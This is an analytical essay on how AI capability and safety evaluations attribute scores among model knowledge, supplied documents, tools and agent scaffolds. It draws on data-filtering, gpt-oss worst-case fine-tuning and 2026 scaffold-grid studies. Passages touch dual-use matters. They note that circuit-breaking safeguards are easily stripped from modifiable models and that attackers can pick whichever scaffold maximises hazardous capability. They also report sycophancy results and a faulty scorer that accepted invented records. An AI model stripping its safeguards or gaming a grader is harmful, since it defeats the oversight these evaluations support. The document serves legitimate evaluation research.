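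From this table alone, an evaluator would conclude that the filter works. The filtered models know little or nothing about the hazardous topics and are as capable as before at everything else, so releasing one would seem to give an attacker almost no help.

The team then ran an open-book test with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They asked for questions that experts could answer unaided, and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Every model took the test twice, once with only the questions and once with the abstracts as well. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post on the study, describes how the filtered models did relative to the unfiltered one.

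| | Closed book | Open book |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | Better than the filtered models | Good |
| Filtered models | Close to chance | Good, a little below the unfiltered model |

Most of the filter's effect disappears when the prompt includes the abstract. An evaluator who ran only the open-book test would correctly measure a small effect from removing tens of millions of documents, but would miss the large effect in the closed-book test. EleutherAI suggests that the filtered models still trail slightly in the open-book test because the best answers may combine what a model remembers with what it has just read.

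The study is limited to multiple-choice questions and to models with 6.9 billion parameters and no training as chatbots. The team stopped once the unfiltered model reached 50 percent on the standard WMDP-Bio test. A leading model knows far more, so filtering might lower its score more, but it might also make better use of a page. Switching off a browser is free, but few groups can repeat this experiment at the scale of a leading model, since even these small models came out of a computing contract worth $476,000.

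### What an addition test and a removal test would credit

Invented scores with the same pattern illustrate how credit is divided between the knowledge that the filter removes (K) and the page (S). Suppose the filtered model scores 25 percent closed-book and 80 percent open-book, while the unfiltered model scores 45 and 85 percent. The interaction between K and S is 85 − 45 − 80 + 25 = −15 points.

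| Component | Addition effect | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in the model (K) | 20 | 5 | 12.5 |
| Page in the prompt (S) | 55 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Sum | 75 | 45 | 60 |

An addition test, which compares the two models closed-book, attributes 20 points to the model's own knowledge. A removal test, which takes that knowledge away but keeps the page, attributes 5. Here the addition effects exceed the total gain and the removal effects fall short of it, the reverse of the eight-arm example. An ablation therefore makes the model's knowledge look almost harmless, whereas in that example it made the model look dangerous. If either component alone delivers the whole gain, both removal effects fall to zero, as they do for two interchangeable models.

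The 20-point and 5-point figures suit different decisions. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can run the model and connect it to a search tool. The 5-point figure is then closer to what filtering would prevent, provided that search finds the page. A company that keeps the weights private also controls the tools. O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a company could train on filtered data and give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers. Knowledge trained into the model would instead go to every user. If nobody outside the trusted group can supply the papers another way, the filter's full 20-point effect applies to everyone else.

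A low removal effect also doesn't indicate how dangerous the whole system is. In the invented grid, the filtered model with the page scores 80, and that is the score that matters for misuse, whichever component is responsible for it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a model so that its internal processing breaks down when it meets hazardous biology. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. Circuit breaking therefore impairs the model's use of a page, whereas filtering only removes what the model remembers. A closed-book test of circuit breaking on a filtered model would show little benefit, since that model already scores near chance, but the benefit appears in open-book results. EleutherAI notes that people who can modify a model can easily remove this safeguard, so the benefit may not last.

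### When someone has to find the page

The open-book test assumes a perfect search, one that always returns the right abstract and nothing misleading. Real searches fail. Suppose the filtered model finds the page with probability $q_F$ and the unfiltered model with probability $q_U$, and that a failed search leaves the closed-book score unchanged. With the invented scores, success with search is then

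$$v(S) = 25 + 55\,q_F, \qquad v(KS) = 45 + 40\,q_U,$$

and the interaction between knowledge and search is $40\,q_U - 55\,q_F$.

If both models search equally well, the interaction is $-15q$, so knowledge and search remain substitutes, but weaker ones as search gets worse. At $q = 0.5$, the removal effect of knowledge is 12.5 points instead of 5. But a model that knows a field also knows which terms to search for and which result to trust. If the unfiltered model finds the page 80 percent of the time and the filtered one 40 percent, search brings them to 77 and 47. The removal effect of knowledge is then 30 points, more than its addition effect, and the interaction is +10. Knowledge and search start to reinforce each other once the unfiltered model finds the page about 1.4 times as often as the filtered one. *Deep Ignorance* can't show whether that happens, because its models never searched.

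The same issue affects how much a person needs the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues argue in a footnote that where search can supply the missing knowledge, a language model probably adds little uplift, because people could use the search tool themselves. Their own questions fit this argument, since they were meant to be answerable by anyone with the abstract in hand. Active Site's laboratory trial loosely fits too, since people with only the web completed the core tasks about as often as people who also had models. The computer-based trial is evidence against it, because novices without models had the same web access and plenty of time but mostly failed to find the answers. The argument seems right when people already have the relevant page, but it seems to underestimate how hard that page can be to find.

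A search tool can't replace knowledge that isn't on the web, so the addition and removal effects of a model's knowledge should be more similar in that case. Biology evaluations now include questions written to test such knowledge, and a study by OpenAI used several.

### OpenAI's gpt-oss models and the browser

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company trained the larger one further to try to find its strongest performance in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the results with those of other models. The arms of the comparison differ in tools as well as in model.

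| Configuration | Web browser | Further training by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released, compared with other open models | No | No |
| gpt-oss, strongest biology version | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss, strongest cybersecurity version | Yes, with a terminal | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, in OpenAI's tests | No | No |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, in tests with SecureBio | With and without | No |

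When no model had a browser, at least one other open model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology evaluations. With a browser and the further training, gpt-oss was generally the strongest open model, though often by a small margin. It was about level with Kimi K2 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and slightly ahead of DeepSeek at finding errors in protocols, and its scores on long written answers were within noise of all three rivals' scores. Across four tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, it averaged about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek with a browser. It did about as well on those tests as OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 on one by a single point and scored lower on the rest.

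The gain from the weakest gpt-oss arm to the strongest can't be credited to the browser. Wallace and colleagues put most of the improvement in biology down to two changes, the browser and the fact that the strongest version answers questions the released model declines. On the test of long written answers the released model scores zero because it refuses, and in a table of results that zero looks exactly like ignorance. (Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, uses the term "credit-assignment error" for a related mistake, in which an added safeguard gets the credit for a request that the provider had already blocked.)

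The comparison with DeepSeek suits a decision about release and leaves a browser on both sides, but it is still uneven. OpenAI gave DeepSeek no further training and did not build it the same tools, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore underestimate what the other open models could do. To gauge what browsing could add to an open model, they also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, but that brings in another company's software and perhaps its training. Nearly all these differences favor gpt-oss, so the 3 to 5 points are more likely to overstate its advantage than to understate it, and a result in which a rival wins deserves more trust than one in which gpt-oss wins. The paper also acknowledges a weakness in using a small margin to argue for release, because a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, can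 still reach a dangerous level.

For TroubleshootingBench, biologists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had used in the laboratory and that can't be found online, then asked what had gone wrong in a faulty run. gpt-oss led the other open models most clearly on this benchmark, both with and without the further training. If its lead came mainly from the browser, the lead should have been largest on questions with answers on the web. The result is weak evidence that the lead came from the model rather than the tool, since general background from the web could help with unpublished procedures too.

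OpenAI had also reduced the biology text in gpt-oss's training data, cutting several datasets by about half. The model still matched OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained without that cut, on both biology and general benchmarks. This result does not clearly contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving some datasets is a much smaller change than removing nearly every document on a topic, and gpt-oss and o4-mini also differ in other ways.

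### Tools that agents don't use

In cybersecurity the browser made little difference. The tasks were mostly capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string. According to a model that classified the runs, gpt-oss did not try to browse in 74 percent of cases, even after further training with the browser, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4 percent of the time. If the 4 percent refers to all attempts, removing the browser could hardly have lowered the score by more than about 4 points. The further training brought only a slight gain on the hardest challenges, within the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses that browsing does not fix, such as poor time management.

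This small effect was measured with a restricted browser. Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so OpenAI blocked the sites that hosted them, along with any page containing the hidden string or, in most cases, the challenge's name. With the whole web open, the test would have measured copying instead of skill. For one biology test, OpenAI also blocked a site that publishes protocols. A reported effect of "search" is therefore the effect of the web minus the evaluator's blocklist, and two studies with different blocklists have switched different components on and off.

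OpenAI also used five simulated networks, in which every model scored zero unless it received hints. Only a complete solution would have raised the score, so an ablation without hints would have shown no effect for any component, even if a better model or tool had brought the system closer to a solution.

In the newer *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) tested eight models as agents on three molecular biology tasks that require writing code. Each task has its own set of tools, which is the same for every model. One task provides only Python and a command line, while the other two add web search and specialized software. The design can compare models given those tools, but it can't measure a tool's effect, because the tools change only when the task does. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 on the task without web search and 0.51 on a task with it, in which the agent programs a laboratory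 robot, but this difference doesn't show that search lowers performance.

Still, developing the benchmark produced some evidence about supplied knowledge. In the robot task, the agents regularly looked for a kit's instruction manual online, but their web tool couldn't retrieve it. Human experts, who took the same tasks as a baseline, could read the manual on the web, so Liu and colleagues put a copy in the agents' files, replacing search for that one document.

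Liu and colleagues also gave agents a program that simulates the robot. They suspect that the agents did not always use it to check their work thoroughly, since a physical test went better. In that test, a person ran scripts by OpenAI's o4-mini on a real robot and passed any error messages back to the model until the script ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The setups differed in other ways, including the robot. But an experiment that switches a tool on measures the effect of making it available, so the tool will look weaker than it is if the agent neglects it.

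The clearest interaction is between the model and the prompt. An early version of the prompt included more biological and methodological hints, which raised the scores of the models of the time, but later models did better with a simpler prompt and less guidance. Liu and colleagues mention this as a detail of development and give no scores. Still, because the effect of the hints reversed, the interaction holds on any scoring scale. An evaluator who had tested the hints on the older models and kept them would have underestimated the newer ones.

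## Crossing models with scaffolds: a capability study and a safety study

Hints in a prompt can help one generation of models and hold back the next, which an evaluator who tries only one prompt will miss. A crossed design avoids this problem by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. In a grid with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold, differences along a row measure the effect of changing the scaffold, and differences down a column measure the effect of changing the model. Two studies from 2026 used this design with several leading models, one to test how well they did a job and the other to test how safely they behaved.

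### Five models in three scaffolds

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants whose questions call for web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, in descending order of capability, along with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The study used the 53 questions of GAIA's Level 1 and the 86 harder ones of Level 2. Each model was to attempt each question three times in each of three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. Starace published the hypotheses and the analysis plan before collecting any data.

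In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool in a single loop. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the same model plans, carries out the plan, and then checks the answer, which it can send back. In the planner-executor scaffold, the model writes a plan without tools and then follows it from a fresh prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at Level 2, excluding the runs that a software defect cut short.

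| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 83.7 | 82.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 74.4 | 71.0 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 50.7 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 |

Opus scores 28 points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. How GPT-5.5 compares with Opus also depends on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 leads by 21 points in ReAct, trails by 6 in the planner-actor-rater scaffold, and ties in the planner-executor one.

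To test whether scaffolds affect all AI models alike, Starace fitted two statistical models of the odds of a correct answer. In the first, each scaffold multiplies every AI model's odds by the same factor. In the second, that factor can differ between AI models. If the first were true, the test statistic would be near 8. It was between 81 and 122, depending on how Starace treated unfinished runs, so the interaction between scaffold and AI model is well beyond chance. The test uses the odds scale, but the interaction holds on any scale because some scaffolds help one AI model and hurt another. At Level 1, switching from ReAct to the planner-executor scaffold lowered Haiku's score from 46 percent to 23 and raised Sonnet's from 66 to 80.

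Starace had predicted that the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold would be smaller for stronger models, on the theory that they need less help. At Level 1, once defective runs were excluded, the prediction held among the Anthropic models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, and Starace rejected the prediction. The data fit two explanations. Hard tasks may leave more of a strong model's ability unused when the scaffold is poor. Alternatively, the small gap for Opus at Level 1 may reflect a ceiling, since Opus answered more than 80 percent of those questions in every scaffold, which left little room for any scaffold to help.

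Little evidence supports the stronger claim that the best Anthropic model is the *most* sensitive. The 95 percent intervals for the three Level 2 gaps overlap, running from 21 to 36 points for Opus, 13 to 33 for Sonnet and 17 to 36 for Haiku. GPT-5.5, which scored highest of the five models in ReAct, had the smallest Level 2 gap, at 6 points.

The gap is a maximum minus a minimum, so it can't be negative, and its interval will nearly always exclude zero. Starace calls GPT-5.5 at Level 2 a borderline case because the interval for its gap, 1.9 to 13.2 points, excludes zero. The direct comparison between the same two scaffolds has an interval from −1.6 to 13.2, which is compatible with no difference. With noise of the size in this study, three equally good scaffolds would show a gap of roughly 4 points on average. Noise could therefore explain a gap of 5 points, but not one of 20 or more.

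Starace also predicted that planning first would help on questions with an attached document, an interaction between scaffold and task type. Only 16 questions had such documents. The prediction held in one of ten combinations of model and level, and that result disappeared when the defective runs were excluded. Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered every Level 2 document question correctly with ReAct, so planning first could not have improved their scores there.

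All the models ran with extended reasoning off to control costs, although the published plan had it on. The scores therefore reflect less than the models' full ability, and the gaps between scaffolds might differ with reasoning on. For example, a written plan could matter less to a model that already plans before it acts.

### One scaffold with different tools

The published plan also called for the same tools in every scaffold. In the runs, ReAct kept the tools of the standard GAIA software, which include a command line, Python and a web browser that stays on a page between steps. The other two scaffolds had a search tool instead of the browser, and also had a text editor. Every comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effect of the loop's structure with the effect of the tools, a case of aliasing that Starace acknowledges.

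Write $v(\text{loop}, \text{tools})$ for Opus's success rate, with A for the ReAct loop and R for the planner-actor-rater loop. The 28 points then split in two:

$$v(R,\text{search})-v(A,\text{browser}) = \big[v(R,\text{browser})-v(A,\text{browser})\big] + \big[v(R,\text{search})-v(R,\text{browser})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the loop and the second is the effect of the tools. Nobody ran the planner-actor-rater loop with the browser, so the data fit any split between the two effects. The new loop could even have made results worse, with the new tools more than making up for it.

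The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain any difference between them. For Opus at Level 2, they differ by 1.3 points, with an interval from −3.5 to 6.6. For Sonnet, they differ by 3.5 points, also within noise. Nearly all of the large effect for these two models therefore appears in the comparison with ReAct, where both the loop and the tools differ. This hints that the tools are responsible but doesn't prove it, because the planning scaffolds also share a written plan, which ReAct lacks.

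The planner-actor-rater scaffold beats the planner-executor one by 26 points with Haiku but loses to it by 11 with Gemini, and both intervals exclude zero. The interaction between model and scaffold therefore holds despite the flaw, but the headline figure of 28 points cannot be attributed to the loop alone.

Tools also differed between the rows, because the search tool passes each request to the model provider's own search service where one exists. Claude searched with Anthropic's service and Gemini with Google's. At Level 2, the planner-actor-rater scaffold clearly beat ReAct for all three Anthropic models but not for Gemini or GPT-5.5. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on the model's family, but it may depend on the family's search service instead, and this grid can't separate the two. The tool-call counts also mix the effect of the scaffold with that of its tools. Models made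 22 calls per Level 2 question in ReAct and about 6 in the planner-executor scaffold, but a browser that moves page by page needs more calls than a tool that returns search results all at once.

A fourth column, with the ReAct loop and the search tool, would have fixed most of this but added 2,085 runs, a third of the original plan. Crossing all three loops with both tool sets would have doubled the plan to 12,510 runs. Neither is needed to choose among the three finished packages, since a user gets the loop and the tools together.

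### Runs that never finished

Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. All 348 unfinished runs used Anthropic's models. A few failed because the context had grown too long or a content filter stepped in, but 314 failed because of a single defect. Midway through the study, Anthropic's interface began returning an error code that its own published software did not recognize. The error appeared when a model tried to open a web address that the scaffold had already cleared from its context to save space. The next request then failed and ended the run. Starace's patch stopped the software from crashing, but runs that hit the error still ended early.

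None of the 314 runs were in ReAct, which has a browser and never uses the tool that failed. Because of this difference in tools, only the two planning scaffolds lost data, and only for three of the five models. For Opus at Level 2, the planner-actor-rater scaffold lost 43 of 258 runs this way. Of the remaining 215 runs, 180 had correct answers, and the size of the gap depends on what the analyst assumes about the 43 lost runs.

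| Treatment of the 43 runs | ReAct (%) | Planner-actor-rater (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 55.8 | 69.8 | 14.0 |
| Leave them out | 55.8 | 83.7 | 27.9 |
| Count them as correct | 55.8 | 86.4 | 30.6 |

Counting the lost runs as wrong shows what a user of this software would have got that month, but it is a poor estimate of what Opus can do. Leaving them out assumes that 36 of the 43 would have succeeded, the same rate as among the finished runs. That is probably a little generous, because an address drops out of the context only in long runs, and long runs tend to come from hard questions. But the failures depended more on when the runs took place than on how hard the questions were. Of Sonnet's 109 failures, 105 came in the third attempt, although all three attempts used the same questions. If only half of Opus's 43 lost runs would have succeeded, the gap is 22 points.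 The most plausible gap is somewhere in the twenties.

As a check, Starace repeated the analysis on the questions that every combination of model and scaffold had finished at least once. The Opus gap was 13.7 points, close to the 14.0 in the first row of the table. This agreement is very weak evidence, because the check still counts the unfinished attempts at those questions as wrong, which is the assumption it was supposed to test. Using only the first attempt at each question would be a better check, because the defect affected no Opus run in that attempt. This would leave 86 Level 2 questions per scaffold and widen the intervals, but it would leave no gap in the grid of models and scaffolds.

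How lost runs are handled affects the conclusions as well as the effect sizes. Opus's best scaffold at Level 1 is ReAct if lost runs count as wrong, 13 points ahead of the planner-executor scaffold, but the two are within a point of each other if those runs are excluded. The predicted decline in sensitivity from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus appears at Level 1 only if lost runs are excluded.

When every cell in the grid is full, each row and column average covers the same questions, so the averages are comparable. If results are lost unevenly across the grid, the averages are no longer comparable. Analysts can then report the best and worst cases, as the table does, or rerun the lost cells.

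### When the scaffold does the model's work

A grid can also make very different models look alike. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited a benchmark in which an agent must download trade records page by page from an unreliable server, remove the duplicates and submit a clean list. In the published setup, the scaffold retried failed requests, went through the pages, removed the duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models, Claude and Kimi, both scored 97.5 out of 100. A script that replaced the model with fixed rules scored 96.8, although an agent normally scores zero without a model.

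The scorer was also faulty. It graded the format of the submission and the agent's own report about it, and a list of invented records got the same score as the correct list. The team crossed the scaffold and scorer repairs in a two-by-two design with seven models. With the original scaffold, all seven tied under either scorer because they had submitted identical files. When the models made the decisions themselves, the old scorer misgraded the differences between them. With both repairs, scores in a set of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974. The scorer can therefore interact with the model too, although evaluators rarely list it as a component.

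Scaffolds also affect scores on less extreme benchmarks. On τ-bench, which tests agents that handle customer requests, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that switching among the benchmark's own four scaffolds moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a 0-to-1 scale and changed the models' ranking.

### Six models, four setups and an average

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, March 2026, revised October) applied the same kind of grid to safety. It crossed six models (Mistral Large 2, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6) with a direct call and three scaffolds, using four benchmarks. BBQ's multiple-choice questions tempt a model to rely on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. A third set mixes prompts that a model should refuse with harmless ones that sound dangerous. In the fourth, which tests sycophancy, a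 user describes their views before asking for an opinion, and the model can agree or choose the other answer. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained.

One scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the prompt. In another, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed the first answer, which the model could then revise once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each separately and combined the results.

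| Setup | Safe answers, all models and benchmarks (%) | Change from a direct call (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 75.9 | |
| ReAct | 75.1 | −0.8 |
| Critic | 75.0 | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | 68.6 | −7.3 |

Gringras set a margin of 2 points in advance, within which a scaffold would count as equivalent to a direct call. ReAct and the critic passed, and map-reduce fell far outside. However, only about a quarter of the ReAct runs used a tool, and the scaffold called the model a second time only in those runs. Most of the ReAct answers therefore came from a single call with a longer prompt, so the result is weak evidence about agents with real tools.

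The critic's result is an average of larger effects. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4 points but lowered accuracy by 17 points, from 85 percent to 68, on the BBQ questions where the passage gives the answer. Only 4 of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark stayed within the 2-point margin, so the equivalence depends on this mix of benchmarks.

The same holds for the 7.3-point loss. Map-reduce lowered scores by 19 points on TruthfulQA and about 8 on BBQ, raised them by 8 on the refusal set and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Weighting the four benchmarks equally, instead of by their number of answers, gives a loss of a little under 5 points. Leaving out Opus, which also helped build the evaluation software, gives a loss of 5.6. The gain on refusals is also mixed, because GPT-5.2 stopped refusing many harmless prompts but Llama 4 refused fewer dangerous ones.

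### A scaffold that changes the question

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and map-reduce usually fails to pass the answer options to its workers. The splitting step receives the question with its lettered options and writes sub-questions, and each worker call gets only its own sub-question. The combining step then gets the original question and has to pick a letter from answers to sub-questions that usually omitted the options. Gringras logged 150 map-reduce runs and found lettered options in 75 of the prompts to the splitting step, but in only 8 of the 423 worker prompts.

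To measure how much this matters, the study added an arm that copied the options into every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. Five models answered the same 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
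| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

For Opus, the missing options seem to account for nearly all of the loss. For Llama 4 they account for none of it, and for GPT-5.2 the interval for their share runs from 4 to 67 percent. This arm restored the options together with an extra instruction, so that instruction may account for part of the recovery. Still, much of the loss in four of the models comes from a fault in how the scaffold handled the test, which would not affect a user whose questions have no lettered options.

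Gringras ran 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and the results don't support attributing the whole effect to the change in format. The open-ended versions scored 5 points higher on BBQ and 6 points higher on TruthfulQA, whereas map-reduce scored lower on both. On sycophancy, the open-ended version scored 20 points higher. A program matched the letters in the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these differences combine the effects of format and scorer.

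The wording inside a scaffold also matters. In a further experiment, every scaffold made four calls in the same arrangement, and only the instructions to the reviewing steps differed. Replacing a minimal instruction with an aggressive warning about bias lowered Mistral's BBQ accuracy from 89 percent to 67 percent and changed Opus's by one point. A scaffold's name is therefore a poor guide to what it does. On the same 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold and 4 points in the map-reduce scaffold of LangChain, a popular software library. The workers in LangChain's version see the original question. The 7.3-point figure applies to one implementation, with its own splitting rule, prompts and way of handling options, and not to map-reduce in general.

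### Opposite signs

The pooled effect of map-reduce on sycophancy is +0.4 points, but two of the five models in that average moved by more than 15 points each, in opposite directions.

| | Direct call (% not sycophantic) | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0 | 32.2 | −16.8 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0 | 29.8 | +18.8 |
| Opus minus Llama 4 | 38.0 | 2.4 | −35.6 |

The scaffold's main effect over these two models is the average of −16.8 and 18.8, which is +1 point. The interaction is 35.6 points. GPT-5.2 gained 3.3 points, Mistral gained 1.2 and DeepSeek lost 4.2, so the five changes nearly cancel. A larger sample would not help, because it would only make the estimate of an uninformative average more precise. (Cancellation also shrinks the scaffold's variance share, which Gringras puts at 0.5 percent and whose meaning is in dispute.)

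The last row is the one that bears on a model's own contribution. When called directly, Opus resists the user's opinion far more often than Llama 4 does, but in the map-reduce scaffold they resist it almost equally often. An evaluator who compared the two only in that scaffold would conclude that the choice of model hardly matters for sycophancy.

Gringras offers a possible reason for the opposite signs. Opus copied the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions in about half of its runs, and Llama 4 did so in about a quarter. Opus gave the independent answer 19 percent of the time when it copied them, compared with 46 percent when it didn't. Splitting the question may therefore hide the user's views from Llama 4's workers but pass them on to Opus's. Hiding them would help Llama 4, which otherwise nearly always agrees with the user. However, Gringras did this analysis after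 the results were in and grouped the runs by what the models wrote. Strongly political questions might both invite copying and make the user's view harder to resist, so copying may not have caused the lower rate of independent answers.

Missing cells also distort these comparisons. Gringras discarded all 2,000 of Gemini's sycophancy answers after finding that an older version of the model had produced them. Gemini's 89.6 percent average for direct calls therefore leaves out the benchmark on which every other model did badly. Opus averages 85.2 percent with sycophancy included but about 94 percent without it, which puts it ahead of Gemini. The overall averages can't separate the difference between Gemini and the other models from the effect of averaging over three benchmarks instead of four.

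A scaffold's average effect over models estimates its effect on a model drawn at random from the list. That can be useful to developers building a scaffold for many models. A company deciding whether to release one model needs the scaffold's effect on that model. If the effect is positive for some models and negative for others, the average isn't even a rough guide. Testing for an interaction first helps, but a small study will often fail to detect one.

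Neither grid measured misuse. Gringras tested bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and refusals and deliberately left out dangerous capabilities, and GAIA's questions are harmless. For a hazardous capability, the relevant cell is often the highest in the row, since an attacker can try several scaffolds and keep whichever works. In Starace's Level 2 grid, the best cells for Gemini, Opus and GPT-5.5 are 86, 84 and 82 percent, only 4 points apart, while in ReAct the same three models are 21 points apart. Luck tends to inflate the highest of several noisy scores, so an evaluator should rerun the best combination on new questions before reporting its score.

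## Model against scaffold: which explains more of the score

Grids like those of Starace and Gringras contain dozens of comparisons. In 2026, several groups reduced such grids to a single answer about whether the model or the scaffold explains more of the differences in score. In one grid the scaffold matters nearly eight times as much as the model, while in another the model matters nine times as much as the scaffold, and neither result comes from an arithmetic mistake.

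### Nine scores and a ratio of 7.8

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks, the scaffold often affects the score more than the choice among leading models of similar ability. Their main evidence is a three-by-three grid of models and scaffolds, tested on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in real software projects.

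The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history in the prompt, never retries a failed tool call and accepts an empty solution. The improved scaffold summarizes older steps, offers fewer tools and retries failures. The full scaffold also makes the model check its work at each step and can return to an earlier state when something goes wrong. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted the 100 tasks twice, and the table gives the percentage solved.

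| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues calculated the variance of each model's three scores (their average squared distance from their mean) and averaged it over the models, which gave a "scaffold variance" of 18.5 squared points. They then calculated the variance of the three models' scores within each scaffold and averaged it over the scaffolds, which gave a "model variance" of 2.4. The ratio of scaffold variance to model variance is 7.8.

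The nine scores can also be split into model, scaffold and interaction effects. GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold scored 65.5. The overall average is 58.1, GLM-5.1's average is 0.1 above that, and the full scaffold's average is 5.1 above it. These add up to 63.2, and the remaining 2.3 points are the interaction. Doing this for each of the nine scores, then squaring the effects and averaging them by type, gives three components.

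| Component | Squared points | Share of the spread among the nine scores |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | 16.7 | 88% |
| Model | 0.6 | 3% |
| Interaction | 1.8 | 9% |

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, prove how these components relate to the two averages. Within one model's row, a score differs from the row's average by the scaffold's effect plus the interaction, so the row's variance contains both. The cross terms cancel over the whole grid because the interactions in any column add up to zero. The same argument works for columns, and therefore

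$$\text{scaffold variance} = V_{\text{scaffold}} + V_{\text{interaction}} = 16.7 + 1.8 = 18.5,$$

$$\text{model variance} = V_{\text{model}} + V_{\text{interaction}} = 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4.$$

About three quarters of the published "model variance" is interaction. Zhang, Xu and colleagues define model variance in one formula as the spread of the models' averages, which would be 0.6, but their ratio uses 2.4.

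The interaction enters both averages equally, so it changes their ratio but not which is larger. The ratio of the main effects alone is about 30. A large interaction would pull the published ratio toward 1, so a ratio near 1 could mean either that model and scaffold matter equally, or that neither has much effect on average and the score depends on how they are paired. The published ratio of 7.8 is good evidence that these scaffolds differed more than these models, but its size is hard to interpret.

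### Six ranking reversals

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also count ranking reversals, where one model leads another in one scaffold and trails it in a different one. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons, and six are reversals. Six is the maximum for a grid of this size, because each pair of models can have at most two reversals. If the lead changes across three scaffolds, one model leads in two of them and the other leads in the third, so the third scaffold forms a reversal with each of the first two.

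Three of the six reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is a single run because each cell has 200 runs. Kimi leads GPT-5.4 by half a point in the improved scaffold, and GLM leads Kimi by half a point in the minimal one. Both pairs were tied in the first of the two rounds. That round alone shows three reversals, while the second shows six.

Chance alone would produce a similar number of reversals. If the three models were equally good in every scaffold, noise would decide their order each time. Each comparison would then have a 50 percent chance of being a reversal, for an average of 4.5 out of nine, and six reversals would appear in about 47 percent of such grids. The count therefore can't be used to distinguish models that suit different scaffolds from models that are equally good.

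The amount of noise depends on what would change if the study were repeated. If Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the same 100 tasks, the scores would change very little, since their two rounds never differ by more than one task in any cell. That is unusually steady for agents. If even 20 of the 100 tasks were toss-ups, two rounds would typically differ by two or three tasks. Noise as small as that between the two actual rounds would add less than 0.1 squared points of interaction, far below the 1.8 observed.

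The results could change much more with a different 100 tasks. Suppose any two combinations disagree on about 15 tasks in 100. The gap between two combinations then has a standard error of 3.9 points, and task sampling alone would on average produce 3.3 squared points of interaction and 1.7 of model variance, even if the true values were zero. The observed values, 1.8 and 0.6, are lower. The scaffold component of 16.7 is ten times what chance would add. So the grid shows the three scaffolds differ in quality, but it gives little reason to think the models' true ranking depends on the scaffold.

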